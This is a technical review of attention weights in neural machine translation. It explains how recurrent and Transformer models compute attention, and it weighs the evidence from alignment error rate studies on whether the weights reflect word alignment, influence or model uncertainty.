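# Attention weights in neural machine translation as evidence of word correspondence and model uncertainty

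## How a translation model computes attention weights, and three ways to read them

Neural machine translation uses a single neural network, trained on sentences paired with their translations, to translate text. The network writes its translation one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In the encoder-decoder designs that became dominant after 2014, the network also computes a set of numbers, called attention weights, over the original sentence (the source) before it writes each new token. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Each weight sets one source position's share in a summary of the source, which the model uses to predict the next token.

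Attention weights are easy to extract and plot. On a grid with source words along one edge and the translation along the other, they look much like the charts human annotators draw to show which word translates which. So researchers have used them as a word alignment, which is a set of links between source words and the target words that translate them. Researchers have also used them as a record of which source words drove a given output word. Some have taken weights spread thinly over many positions as a sign of model uncertainty about the translation. These are separate claims, and the way the weights are computed explains why one could hold for a model while the other two fail.

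### The 2014 attention mechanism

In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder turns the source sentence into vectors (lists of numbers), and the decoder produces the translation from them. The first such neural systems compressed the whole source sentence into one vector of fixed length. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) conjectured that this vector was a bottleneck for long sentences. The paper's model, RNNsearch, keeps one vector per source word and computes a new mix of these vectors at every output step.

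The RNNsearch encoder consists of two recurrent networks, which process the source sentence word by word and update a state at each word. One runs from left to right and the other from right to left. At source position $j$, the model joins their two states into one vector $h_j$, the encoder state. Together, the two states cover the whole sentence, so $h_j$ holds information about all of it, with most emphasis on the words around position $j$.

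The decoder is a third recurrent network. Its state $s_{i-1}$ summarizes the target prefix, meaning the part of the translation that already exists when word $i$ is due. A small feed-forward network then gives every source position a score:

$$e_{ij} = u^\top \tanh(W s_{i-1} + U h_j)$$

Training sets $u$, $W$ and $U$ together with the rest of the model. A softmax function turns the scores for the $J$ source positions into attention weights:

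$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k=1}^{J} \exp(e_{ik})}$$

The weights mix the encoder states into a single context vector:

$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

From this vector, the previous word $y_{i-1}$ and the previous state, the decoder computes its new state $s_i$. A last function $g$ gives a probability for every word in the target vocabulary:

$$p(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}, x) = g(y_{i-1}, s_i, c_i)$$

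Suppose the source has three words and their scores are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax step goes like this, with a last column that the entropy calculation will need:

| Source position | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight $\alpha$ | $-\alpha \ln \alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0.271 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 0.344 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 0.217 |
| Sum | | 11.107 | 1.000 | 0.832 |

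The context vector is then 0.665 of the first encoder state plus 0.245 of the second plus 0.090 of the third.

Three features of this procedure matter for later uses of the weights. The training objective rewards the model only for giving high probability to correct translations, not for where it places the weights. The model computes the weights for word $i$ before it predicts that word, so the score depends on $s_{i-1}$ and $h_j$ but not on $y_i$. The prediction uses the previous word and the decoder state as well as the context vector, and both of those additional inputs carry information about the target prefix.

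### The Transformer version

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which drops recurrence and uses attention to move nearly all information between positions. Source positions exchange information through self-attention in the encoder, and positions in the target prefix do the same in the decoder. In a third kind, cross-attention, decoder positions attend to the encoder states. Cross-attention is the direct successor of the 2014 mechanism, and "attention" means cross-attention from here on.

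Its scores come from dot products. The model multiplies the decoder's vector at the current step by a learned matrix to get a query $q_i$. It multiplies each encoder state by two other matrices to get a key $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The weight and the output are then

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

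where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. Vaswani and colleagues added the square root because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax into a region where gradients almost vanish.

A Transformer layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices and attention weights. The base model in the 2017 paper has eight heads per layer and six decoder layers, so every output token comes with 48 separate sets of weights over the source. Anyone who wants a single grid has to pick a head or average over several, and the choice is not obvious. In *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) wanted one entropy score per sentence. They tried both the minimum and the average over all heads and layers, since they had no clear reason to prefer one.

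The other change is the residual connection, a shortcut that adds a block's input to its output. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, wrote out the whole cross-attention block as one sum. In slightly simplified notation, with $m$ as the number of the head, it is

$$\tilde{y}_i = \mathrm{LN}\!\left(\sum_{m}\sum_{j=1}^{J} W_O^{m}\, \alpha_{ij}^{m}\, v_j^{m} + b + r_i\right)$$

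Here $W_O^m$ is the matrix that projects head $m$ back to the model's full width, $b$ is a constant vector, and LN is layer normalization, a rescaling step. The residual $r_i$ comes from the decoder's self-attention, so it carries information about the target prefix, and it is added to the sum without an attention weight. Each head's weights add up to 1 over the source regardless of how much the source terms contribute to this sum, so a reader can't judge that contribution from the weights alone.

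### Attention entropy and output entropy

Shannon entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The attention entropy of one output step is

$$H^{\text{att}}_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{J} \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij}$$

Entropy is zero when one source position has all the weight and reaches its maximum, $\ln J$, when all positions have the same weight. In the three-word example it is about 0.83 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), against a maximum of $\ln 3 = 1.10$, so the weights are fairly spread out even though the first word has two thirds of the total. If every score doubles, to 4, 2 and 0, the ranking stays the same but the entropy drops to 0.44. The maximum also grows with sentence length, reaching 3.00 for 20 source tokens, which makes raw values from sentences of different lengths awkward to compare.

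Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2015) made early use of attention entropy in translation in *Agreement-based Joint Training for Bidirectional Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*. In a recurrent Chinese-English model, they found that it averaged 2.21 for the English words "to" and "and", 1.55 for "festival" and 0.19 for "noticing". The frequent grammatical words in their sample had the most diffuse attention.

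Output entropy applies the same formula to a different distribution, the model's probabilities for the next target token over the vocabulary $V$:

$$H^{\text{out}}_i = -\sum_{w \in V} p(y_i = w \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}, x)\, \ln p(y_i = w \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}, x)$$

Fomicheva and colleagues define attention entropy and output entropy, average each over the steps of a sentence, and treat them as separate measures. The two are easy to confuse because both are entropies computed at the same output step, but attention entropy is calculated over a few dozen source positions and output entropy over tens of thousands of possible words. With RNNsearch's 30,000-word vocabulary, the maximum output entropy is 10.3 nats.

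The definitions of attention entropy and output entropy do not require them to rise and fall together. The attention weights in the example, 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, have an entropy of 0.83. With the same weights, depending on the rest of the network, the output could put 0.97 on one word and 0.01 on each of three others, for an entropy of 0.17, or 0.25 on each of four words, for an entropy of 1.39. Experiments are needed to show whether the two entropies rise and fall together in real models.

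### Word alignment before neural networks

The idea of alignment is much older than attention. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues described five statistical models of translation, now known as the IBM models, in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993). Their alignments link each French word to the English word it came from. In their example, "Le programme a été mis en application" translates "And the program has been implemented". "Programme" links to "program", while "mis", "en" and "application" all link to "implemented", and no French word links to "And". A French word with no English source links to an invisible "empty" word.

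Nobody labels these links in the training data. The alignment $a$ is a hidden variable, and the probability of a French sentence $f$ given an English sentence $e$ is a sum over all the alignments that could have produced it:

$$\Pr(f \mid e) = \sum_{a} \Pr(f, a \mid e)$$

Even when each French word may have only one link, the example above allows $7^7$, or 823,543, alignments. Training starts from guessed parameters, such as the probability that "program" becomes "programme". It then computes the probabilities of alignments under those guesses, uses them to re-estimate the parameters, and repeats. Model 1, the simplest of the five, treats every connection as equally likely at the outset, so it ignores word order. The later models add the positions of the words and the number of French words that each English word tends to produce. After training, one can look for the most probable alignment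 of any sentence pair, given both sentences.

To score such alignments, researchers compare them with links drawn by people. Och and Ney (2003), in *A Systematic Comparison of Various Statistical Alignment Models*, warn that correspondence between words is a subjective notion, especially in idioms, free translations and places where one language lacks a function word. Their annotators therefore used two labels. "Sure" links ($S$) are unambiguous, and "possible" links ($P$, which includes all of $S$) cover the doubtful cases. If $A$ is the set of links that a system predicts, the alignment error rate (AER) is

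$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

Lower is better. Take the French "il pleut fort" and the English "it rains hard". An annotator marks pleut–rains and fort–hard as sure. The link il–it is only possible, since neither pronoun refers to anything. A system predicts three links: il–it, pleut–rains and, wrongly, pleut–hard. One of its links is in $S$ and two are in $P$, so

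$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{1 + 2}{3 + 2} = 0.40$$

or 40%. With fort–hard in place of the wrong link, the AER would be 0. It would also be 0 if the system then left out il–it, because a missing "possible" link costs nothing. The measure is kind to cautious systems. One that predicted pleut–rains and nothing else would score 0.33, better than the three-link system, though it leaves two of the three English words without a link.

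Och and Ney trained their models on 1.47 million sentence pairs from the Canadian parliament. Model 1 had an alignment error rate (AER) of 25.9%, and their best model had an AER of 8.7%.

Researchers have to prepare attention weights before scoring them this way. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (Li, 2022) describes the usual method, which links each target word to the source word with the highest weight. The annotators linked the words of one particular translation, and the model would probably produce a different one on its own. Researchers therefore feed the model the reference translation word by word and record the weights as they go, which is called forced decoding.

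### What the 2014 paper claimed about its weights

Bahdanau and colleagues had good evidence that attention improves translation. For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the BLEU score on English-French test sentences from 17.82 to 26.75. BLEU measures overlap with a human reference translation. The gain was largest on long sentences, as they had predicted.

Their evidence about the weights themselves was much more limited. They printed four heatmaps, grids in which a brighter cell means a higher weight. They described the first sentence as arbitrary and drew the other three at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words without unknown vocabulary. The bright cells mostly follow the diagonal, with sensible departures from it. Where "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne", for example, they run backwards because the French reverses the word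 order. They concluded from the heatmaps that the model correctly aligns each target word with the relevant source words, but they reported no AER or comparison with human links. Li points out an odd cell in one of the heatmaps: the English "said" gets nearly as much weight when the model produces the French full stop as when it produces "dit".

The attention pictures in "Attention Is All You Need" (Vaswani et al.) show self-attention inside the encoder, so they don't link words in one language to words in another.

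The wording of the 2014 paper led to much of the later confusion. Bahdanau and colleagues call $\alpha_{ij}$ the probability that target word $i$ "is aligned to, or translated from" source word $j$, then write in the next paragraph that it reflects the "importance" of the encoder state in producing the target word. Cheng and colleagues, writing a year later, call the grid of weights an alignment matrix, describe each cell as the contribution of a source word, and say that two models that both give a cell 0.9 have more confidence in it than two that both give it 0.2.

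Yet both groups state that alignment in these models is not a latent (hidden) variable. As Deng, Kim and colleagues explain in *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention* (2018), a latent alignment model makes one prediction per source position and averages the predictions, whereas attention averages the vectors and makes one prediction from the result. With $z$ for the choice of position and $f$ for the prediction function, the first is $\mathbb{E}[f(x, z)]$ and the second is $f(x, \mathbb{E}[z])$. The two may differ greatly, depending on $f$.

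Suppose two source positions each have a weight of 0.5 and the vocabulary has three words. The first position alone would give the words scores of 6, 0 and 4, and the second would give them 0, 6 and 4. If the output layer is linear, the weighted average of the two positions' vectors gives scores of 3, 3 and 4, so the third word scores highest even though neither position alone would rank it first.

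| Prediction from | Word A | Word B | Word C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 alone | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Position 2 alone | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Latent alignment (average of the two predictions) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Attention (one prediction from the blend) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

The attention model's top choice is word C, which would not be the top choice from either position alone, so it makes little sense to say that C came from position 1 with probability 0.5. The two calculations agree when all the weight is on one position, so "alignment probability" describes sharp attention better than diffuse attention. Deng and colleagues report that the approximation works remarkably well in practice and that the weights often sharpen during training. But in their translation experiments, models that computed the exact latent sum beat standard attention.

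### The three readings

Studies often use these readings together. For example, *Advancing Explainability in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) computed both an attention entropy and a score for agreement with a statistical aligner's links from the same set of Transformer attention weights. But each reading is a different claim about the model and needs its own kind of evidence.

On the correspondence reading, a high weight $\alpha_{ij}$ means that source word $j$ and target word $i$ are translations of each other. This is a claim about the two sentences, so it can be tested against human-annotated links. A low AER on many sentences would support it, particularly if dedicated aligners do no better on the same data. A few heatmaps would be weak evidence. There are reasons to doubt this reading even before any measurement. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) argues that attention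 does not function as a word alignment in the way its counterpart in statistical machine translation did, and notes that each encoder state carries the context of the entire sentence.

Influence is the causal claim that source word $j$ had a large effect on the model's prediction of word $i$. Human links can't test this claim, because a model may produce the right word for reasons that no annotator would guess. The test is to remove a source word or change the weights and measure how the output probabilities change. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what the model used, and plausible if it looks right to a human. Ferrando and colleagues stress that neither a faithful explanation nor a human-like alignment implies the other. The equations allow for this difference, since a model could put its weight on the correct source word while the residual, and so the target prefix,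 determines the prediction.

On the uncertainty reading, high attention entropy at step $i$ means that the model is unsure about word $i$. "Unsure" could mean that the output distribution is spread out, in which case the evidence would be a correlation between attention entropy and output entropy. It could also mean that the translation is likely to be wrong, in which case the evidence would be a correlation between attention entropy and human judgments of quality. These meanings are not interchangeable when a model is badly calibrated, that is, when its probabilities do not match how often it is right. Fomicheva and colleagues connect them by explicitly assuming that the more confident the decoder is, the better the translation. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) raises the possibility of a different explanation for diffuse attention, that the weights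 may spread because several source words are useful at once, as when the French article in "l'homme" depends on the noun after it. Steps where attention is diffuse but the output distribution is sharp would help distinguish the two explanations.

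## How well attention matches word alignments in recurrent models

Correspondence is the easiest of the three readings to test, because human annotators and statistical aligners both produce links to compare the weights with. Several groups made this comparison between 2015 and 2018, using recurrent models. Most of these models compute a single set of weights per output word, so there was no need to choose between attention heads. The Transformer has since replaced them, and Stahlberg (2019) already called it the de facto standard in *Neural Machine Translation*. The numbers below may not apply to it.

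Luong, Pham and Manning (2015) report in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* that they were the first to score attention with alignment error rate (AER). They ran forced decoding on 508 English-German sentence pairs from the European Parliament, for which RWTH Aachen University had published human word alignments. Their single models had AERs between 0.34 and 0.39, depending on the type of attention. This was close to the 0.32 of the Berkeley aligner, a statistical tool, even though their method gave each target word only one link. An ensemble of their models translated better than any single model, but its AER was also 0.34, no lower than that of the best single model.

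### Six translation directions against fast-align

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles compared attention with the output of fast-align, a quick statistical aligner based on IBM Model 2. They used the University of Edinburgh's recurrent models from a 2016 translation competition. They trained fast-align on the same parallel text, then used it to align each source sentence with the neural model's own output, so they did not need forced decoding.

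They computed two scores. Let $F_i$ be the set of source words that fast-align links to output word $i$, and let $T_i$ be the same number of source words with the highest attention weights. Then

$$\text{match}_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } T_i = F_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{mass}_i = \sum_{j \in F_i} \alpha_{ij}$$

For an output word with one link, the match score depends only on whether the linked source word has the highest attention weight. The probability mass score also reflects how large that word's weight is. Koehn and Knowles averaged both scores over the output words, excluding any that fast-align left unlinked.

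Subwords complicate this, because the neural models split rarer words into pieces and fast-align works on whole words. Koehn and Knowles therefore added up the weights over the pieces of a source word and averaged them over the pieces of an output word. Suppose a model translates "die Hundehütte" as "the doghouse" and splits the nouns into "Hunde" + "hütte" and "dog" + "house". For "dog", the weights on "die", "Hunde" and "hütte" are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. For "house", they are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. "Hundehütte" then gets 0.8 from "dog" and 0.9 from "house", which averages to 0.85. If fast-align links "doghouse" to "Hundehütte", the match score for this word is 1 and the mass score is 0.85.

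The results for the six directions were:

| Direction | Match score | Probability mass score |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |

In five of the six directions, the most attended source word is usually the one that fast-align picks. Even in those five, 35 to 40% of the attention goes to other words. A heatmap for one of these models can still look like a good alignment because the bright cells are mostly in the right places.

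Fast-align is an imperfect standard, though. Li lists its AER against human links as 0.27 on the German-English test set, and that of GIZA++, an older and slower statistical aligner, as 0.187. Attention that matched fast-align perfectly would reproduce its mistakes. Some of the 22 to 28% of words that fail to match in the five ordinary directions are probably fast-align's errors. The true agreement could be somewhat higher or lower than the table shows, but errors on that scale can't explain a match score of 14.9%.

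### The German-English model that is off by one

In the German-English example that Koehn and Knowles printed, every attention link appears to be off by one position. They knew of no intuitive explanation for this. They thought such a large divergence was an outlier, but they had also seen one under other data conditions. The translations were good. A German-English model from the same Edinburgh collection scored 34.5 BLEU on news text, the same as the phrase-based statistical system they compared it with.

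A model doesn't have to use attention as an alignment to translate well. Its attention weights can land on the wrong word about 85% of the time without ruining the translation, because the decoder can get the relevant information from a neighboring word's encoder state.

However, this counterexample is narrower than the 14.9% figure makes it look. Because the shift is constant, someone who knew about it could move the whole grid by one position and probably recover a decent alignment, so this model may well keep track of which part of the source it is translating. But the usual method of linking each target word to the source word with the highest weight fails, and a user with no other alignment to check against could not tell this from the weights.

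The shift seems to be a property of particular trained models rather than of the language pair, so each model needs its own check. Ghader, in a 2020 doctoral thesis, reports no such shift in a different recurrent German-English system. *A Convolutional Encoder Model for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) shows attention peaks consistently one token off in example translations from English into both German and French, in models with a convolutional encoder.

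The choice of which target word to match with a set of attention weights is partly a matter of convention. At each step, Luong and colleagues' decoder reads the previous word, computes the weights and predicts the next word. For the scoring functions that compare decoder and encoder states, they assigned the weights to the word the decoder had just read, not to the one it was about to predict. The other choice would shift each alignment by one target word.

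### Human links for 508 sentences

In *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, Ghader and Monz avoided the problem of an automatic standard by using the RWTH human links, this time for German-to-English translation. The set has 508 sentence pairs and 10,534 links, 91% of which annotators marked as sure. Ghader and Monz trained two recurrent systems on 4.2 million sentence pairs, using whole words instead of subwords so that they could sort the results by part of speech.

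The two systems differ only in whether the decoder gets direct information about its attention at earlier steps. In the "non-recurrent" system it does not, although the encoder and decoder are still recurrent networks. The other system uses input feeding, a technique from Luong and colleagues, in which the vector that combines the context vector with the decoder state at one step becomes part of the decoder's input at the next. This gives the decoder a way to keep track of which source words it has already covered.

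| | Non-recurrent attention | Input feeding | GIZA++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AER | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Attention loss | 0.46 | 0.25 | – |
| BLEU, 2016 news test | 22.25 | 25.83 | – |

With input feeding, attention comes close to GIZA++'s alignment error rate of 0.31. But that is a weak result for GIZA++, which Li lists at 0.187 on German-English, so the input-feeding system's error rate is about twice that of a good statistical aligner.

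The table is only weak evidence that better alignment causes better translation. The comparison rests on two systems, and input feeding could improve alignment and translation separately. The non-recurrent system has a very poor AER but loses only 3.6 BLEU points.

AER only takes account of the most attended word, so Ghader and Monz also defined an attention loss that uses the full set of weights. If annotators linked target word $i$ to the source words in a set $A_i$, the loss is

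$$L^{\text{att}}_i = -\frac{1}{|A_i|}\sum_{j \in A_i} \ln \alpha_{ij}$$

When a target word is linked to one source word, the loss is 0 if that source word has all the attention, 0.69 if it has half and 2.30 if it has a tenth. A target word without links was treated as linked to every source word.

### Where the attention goes for nouns, verbs and other words

Overall, 54% of the attention went to linked source words. The share depended heavily on the type of target word:

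| Target word | Attention on linked words | Attention on other words |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | 73% | 27% |
| Noun | 68% | 32% |
| Adjective | 66% | 34% |
| Punctuation | 55% | 45% |
| Adverb | 50% | 50% |
| Conjunction | 50% | 50% |
| Verb | 49% | 51% |
| Preposition | 47% | 53% |
| Determiner | 45% | 55% |
| Pronoun | 45% | 55% |
| Particle | 36% | 64% |

(The 54% does not sit well with the attention losses. With natural logarithms, it implies an average loss of at least 0.62, which is more than either system's reported figure. The losses are safer for comparing word types than as absolute numbers.)

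Ghader and Monz then parsed the German sentences to see which grammatical roles received the attention that did not go to the linked words. For verbs, 16% of this attention went to adverbial elements, including negation, 14% to punctuation, and 9% each to auxiliary verbs, objects and subjects. For nouns, 16% went to punctuation, 12% to the complements of prepositions, and 10% each to determiners and to attributive adjectives or numbers. The share going to punctuation was largest for conjunctions, at 28%.

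These percentages are shares of only the attention that falls outside a word's aligned words, so each role's share of total attention is smaller. About half of a verb's attention goes to words it isn't aligned with, and subjects and objects together receive 18% of that half, or roughly 9% of the verb's total attention.

Attention entropy followed a similar pattern in the input-feeding system, with some of the lowest values for nouns and higher ones for verbs. Annotators linked nouns to 1.1 source words on average and verbs to 1.2, so the number of linked words doesn't explain the difference. For nouns, entropy also correlated strongly with attention loss, meaning that more spread-out attention tended to be further from the human links. High entropy is therefore a usable warning sign of poor alignment for nouns, at least in this system. The correlation doesn't show whether the model is uncertain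 about its translation.

### Errors or useful context

When attention doesn't match the human links, the model may have failed to find the right source word, or it may have found it and also be collecting other information it needs. Koehn and Knowles suggested that a model might attend to a verb's subject and object because they help determine what the verb means. They also affect its form, as with "goes" and "go".

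If mismatches between attention and word alignments are errors, the model should predict words less well where the mismatches are larger. Ghader and Monz tested this with a word prediction loss, the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to the reference word. Verbs had nearly twice the attention loss of nouns, meaning their attention matched the alignments less closely, but they had a lower prediction loss.

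This comparison between word types is weaker than it sounds, because nouns are probably harder to predict regardless of attention, since there are many more of them and many are rare. The English "verbs" in these data also include auxiliaries such as "have" and "will", which are frequent and often easy to guess from the preceding words.

A fairer test checks whether larger mismatches between attention and alignment go with worse predictions within each word type. Ghader and Monz found a relatively high rank correlation between attention loss and prediction loss for nouns and a low one for verbs. Attention entropy also had little correlation with prediction loss for verbs, pronouns and particles.

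For nouns, then, the evidence favors treating mismatches between attention and alignment as errors. The Ghader thesis separately examines the cases where the most attended source word is not linked to the target word. For target nouns, these wrong choices are spread almost evenly over the parts of speech, and 18% of them are other nouns. The model seems to have failed to find the right source word, since it's hard to see how giving most of its attention to a different noun or a comma would help it translate the target noun.

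The wrong choices for verbs have more of a pattern, with 31% being nouns, 17% pronouns and 13% adverbs. Ghader takes the nouns and pronouns to be mostly the verb's subjects and objects, which fits the results by grammatical role. But nouns are common, so even random attention would often land on them, as the thesis acknowledges. Similarly, one can't tell whether the 9% shares for subjects and objects are high without knowing how many of the available words are subjects and objects.

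Ghader and Monz go further and conclude from the low correlation that attention to other words provides context needed to translate verbs. I don't think the correlation shows that much.

A low correlation means that mismatches on verbs do little harm, but it doesn't show that they help. The decoder could be predicting the verb largely from the target prefix, in which case the location of the attention would matter little. For example, "been" is a good guess after "they have", even with very little information from the source.

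### A direct test on ambiguous nouns

Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018), in *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*, tested the context explanation on ambiguous nouns. The German "Schlange", for example, can mean a snake or a line of people, and only the rest of the sentence shows which is meant. If models use attention to gather this context, a model translating an ambiguous noun should put less attention on that noun than it puts on other nouns when translating them, and more on the surrounding words.

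In one study, a recurrent German-English model trained on 5.9 million sentence pairs processed about 6,300 sentences with ambiguous nouns. Fast-align identified the output step at which the model translated each noun. At that step, the ambiguous noun had an average attention weight of 0.63. The average was 0.62 for all nouns and 0.48 for all tokens not split into subwords.

The predicted clear drop did not appear, and the difference between 0.63 and 0.62 is too small to support a conclusion. Even without a drop, the model correctly translated 76% of the ambiguous nouns by the automatic count, and 80% after a manual check of the cases that the automatic method could not classify. In one sentence, it correctly translated "Stelle" as a job rather than a place, with only a little attention on "Leuten" ("people"), one of the words that indicate the meaning.

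Tang and colleagues conclude that the encoder has already put the necessary context into the noun's encoder state, so the decoder can get that context by attending to the noun. Their accuracy figures support this. The model chose the right meaning more often when the noun had a higher weight, and it often left the noun untranslated when the weight was below 0.3. This agrees with Ghader and Monz's finding that, for nouns, attention away from the linked word tends to accompany worse translation.

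Similarly, a verb's encoder state can include information about its subject, so a decoder could produce "goes" instead of "go" without attending to the subject. This possibility weakens but doesn't refute the claim that verbs require spread-out attention, since Tang and colleagues tested only nouns. A direct test would block attention to a verb's subject and object and measure whether the model predicts the verb less well.

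## Getting word alignments out of Transformer models and language models

Unlike most recurrent models, a Transformer has many attention heads, so researchers must choose among them. On one set of 508 German-English sentence pairs with word links marked by humans, alignment error rates (AERs) for ordinary Transformers have ranged from 20.9% to 94.5%, depending on which weights the researchers read and which target word they matched them with.

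### Why averaging the heads gives poor alignments

The simplest approach is to average the attention weights from all heads in all layers, then link each target word to the source word with the highest average weight. Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019, *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*) tried this on a Transformer with three decoder layers. The approach had an alignment error rate (AER) of 66.5% from German to English, compared with 28.4% for fast-align and 21.0% for GIZA++.

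One reason is that the layers differ widely in how well their attention aligns words. *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models* (Garg, Peitz and colleagues, 2019) averaged the heads within each layer of a six-layer decoder and scored the layers separately. For German-English, the bottom three layers all had AERs of 90% or more. The fourth had 41.2%, the fifth 32.6% and the top layer 56.3%. Averaging all six gave 55.8%, much worse than the fifth layer alone. The gap was smaller for the other language pairs, at about six points for English-French and five for Romanian-English.

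Averaging attention weights across heads is most likely to give a wrong alignment when the heads that are useless for alignment are also the most sharply focused. Suppose four heads are active while the model produces "house". Two of them give 0.6 to "Haus" and 0.1 to the full stop, and the other two give 0.1 to "Haus" and 0.8 to the full stop. The averages are 0.35 for "Haus" and 0.45 for the full stop, so the average links "house" to the full stop. In a sentence that Zenkel and colleagues plotted, the averaged weights fell mainly on the final punctuation mark, even though they had masked the end-of-sentence token.

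Heads in the same layer can also disagree because a partial translation has more than one good continuation. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Diverse Translation by Manipulating Multi-Head Attention*, describe a Chinese-English model that had generated "he said:". In the last decoder layer, one head put most of its weight on the Chinese word for "since", another on "decline" and a third on "exports". When they copied one head's weights to all the others, the translation continued with "since september last year", "the decline in exports" or "exports have declined", depending on which head they copied. Averaging these heads mixes the alignments of several translations.

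That example is unusually clear. Sun and colleagues also translated the source word that each head attended to most and looked up the model's probability for that translation as the next word. These translations ranked around fifth on average, far above a random word, but their typical probability was only about 0.5%, against 55% for the model's top choice. When they picked a head at random at every step, BLEU fell from 44.3 to 35.2. Many heads evidently attend most to source words whose translations would be poor choices for the next word.

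### Target words that depend on the source and words that depend on the prefix

Li, Li and colleagues (2019) reached a more negative conclusion about attention in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*. In their six-layer German-English model, the fourth layer did best, with an AER of 54.0%. Linking words only by how strongly they co-occur in the training text, without a neural network, gave 53.0%. Attention did better in Chinese-English, where the best layer had an AER of 45.2% and the co-occurrence method 65.7%.

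Their fifth layer had an AER of 82.4% in German-English, while the fifth layer was the best for Garg and colleagues, at 32.6%. Both models had six decoder layers, so the best layer in one trained model may not be the best in another, even when they have the same number of layers.

Li and colleagues then tried a method that does not use attention weights at all. Their prediction difference measures how much the probability of target word $y_i$ falls when the model loses source word $x_j$:

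$$R_{ij} = p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x) - p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x_{j \to 0})$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the target prefix, and $x_{j \to 0}$ is the source sentence with the embedding (input vector) of word $j$ set to zero. If "house" has a probability of 0.8 with "Haus" in the sentence and 0.1 without it, the difference is 0.7. The method links each target word to the source word with the largest difference.

The same calculation works for the words in the target prefix. This let Li and colleagues sort the target words into two groups. A word is source-driven if the largest effect comes from a source word and prefix-driven if it comes from an earlier target word. About 70% of the words were source-driven. The AERs of the two groups were far apart:

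| | Chinese-English: source-driven | Chinese-English: prefix-driven | German-English: source-driven | German-English: prefix-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference | 33.0% | 63.3% | 33.9% | 65.2% |
| Fast-align | 31.0% | 50.8% | 22.6% | 38.5% |

In one example, the model translates a Chinese sentence as "Zheng he is a world famous navigator". The Chinese sentence has no article, so "a" should not be linked to any source word. Prediction difference linked it to the Chinese word for "navigator" when only source words were candidates. When the target prefix was also included, "is" had the largest effect.

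Li and colleagues conclude that neural models align worse than fast-align because of prefix-driven words. Their results support this for Chinese-English, where prediction difference and fast-align are nearly level on source-driven words. In German-English, prediction difference is 11 points worse than fast-align even on source-driven words. Fast-align also does much worse on prefix-driven words than on source-driven ones, though it doesn't use a target prefix. At least half of the gap between the two groups therefore seems to come from the words themselves. Many of the prefix-driven words are probably function words with no clear counterpart.

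The neural model's alignments were also better on its own output than on the reference translations. Li and colleagues annotated the model's translations of 200 Chinese sentences by hand, and on these prediction difference had an AER of 20.4%, compared with 25.2% for fast-align. So forced decoding probably makes neural alignments look worse than they are.

A model can also have alignment information that its attention weights do not show. Li and colleagues trained a small extra component to predict fast-align's links from the translation model's internal vectors. Trained on the same labels each time, the component had an AER on Chinese-English of 54.5% for a one-layer Transformer and 38.9% for a six-layer one. The deeper model's vectors contained more information about alignment, but no single layer's attention weights in that model gave an AER below 45.2%.

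### The timing argument

Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, argue that the usual way of reading the weights has a flaw that no choice of head can fix. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. At step $i$, the model computes its attention weights from the source sentence and the target prefix, before anything has settled what word $i$ will be.
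2. Two translations of a sentence can share a prefix and differ at word $i$. The weights at step $i$ are then identical for both.
3. The two different words may translate different source words, in which case their correct links differ.
4. One set of weights can't yield two different links, so the alignment is wrong for at least one of the translations.

In the Chinese sentence above, for example, both "since" and "exports" are reasonable next words after "he said:", and they translate different Chinese words. Unless someone intervenes on the heads, the model's attention weights are the same whichever word it writes next.

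The first premise follows directly from the attention equations, and the argument is valid. But it doesn't tell us how often the problem arises. Where only one continuation is plausible, a model can attend to the right source word before it writes the translation. Recurrent and convolutional models also compute their weights before the word, so timing can't explain why Transformers align worse than they do. Ding and colleagues trained all three kinds on the same data, and their German-to-English AERs were:

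| | Convolutional | Recurrent | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, reference translations | 38.5% | 42.8% | 53.4% |
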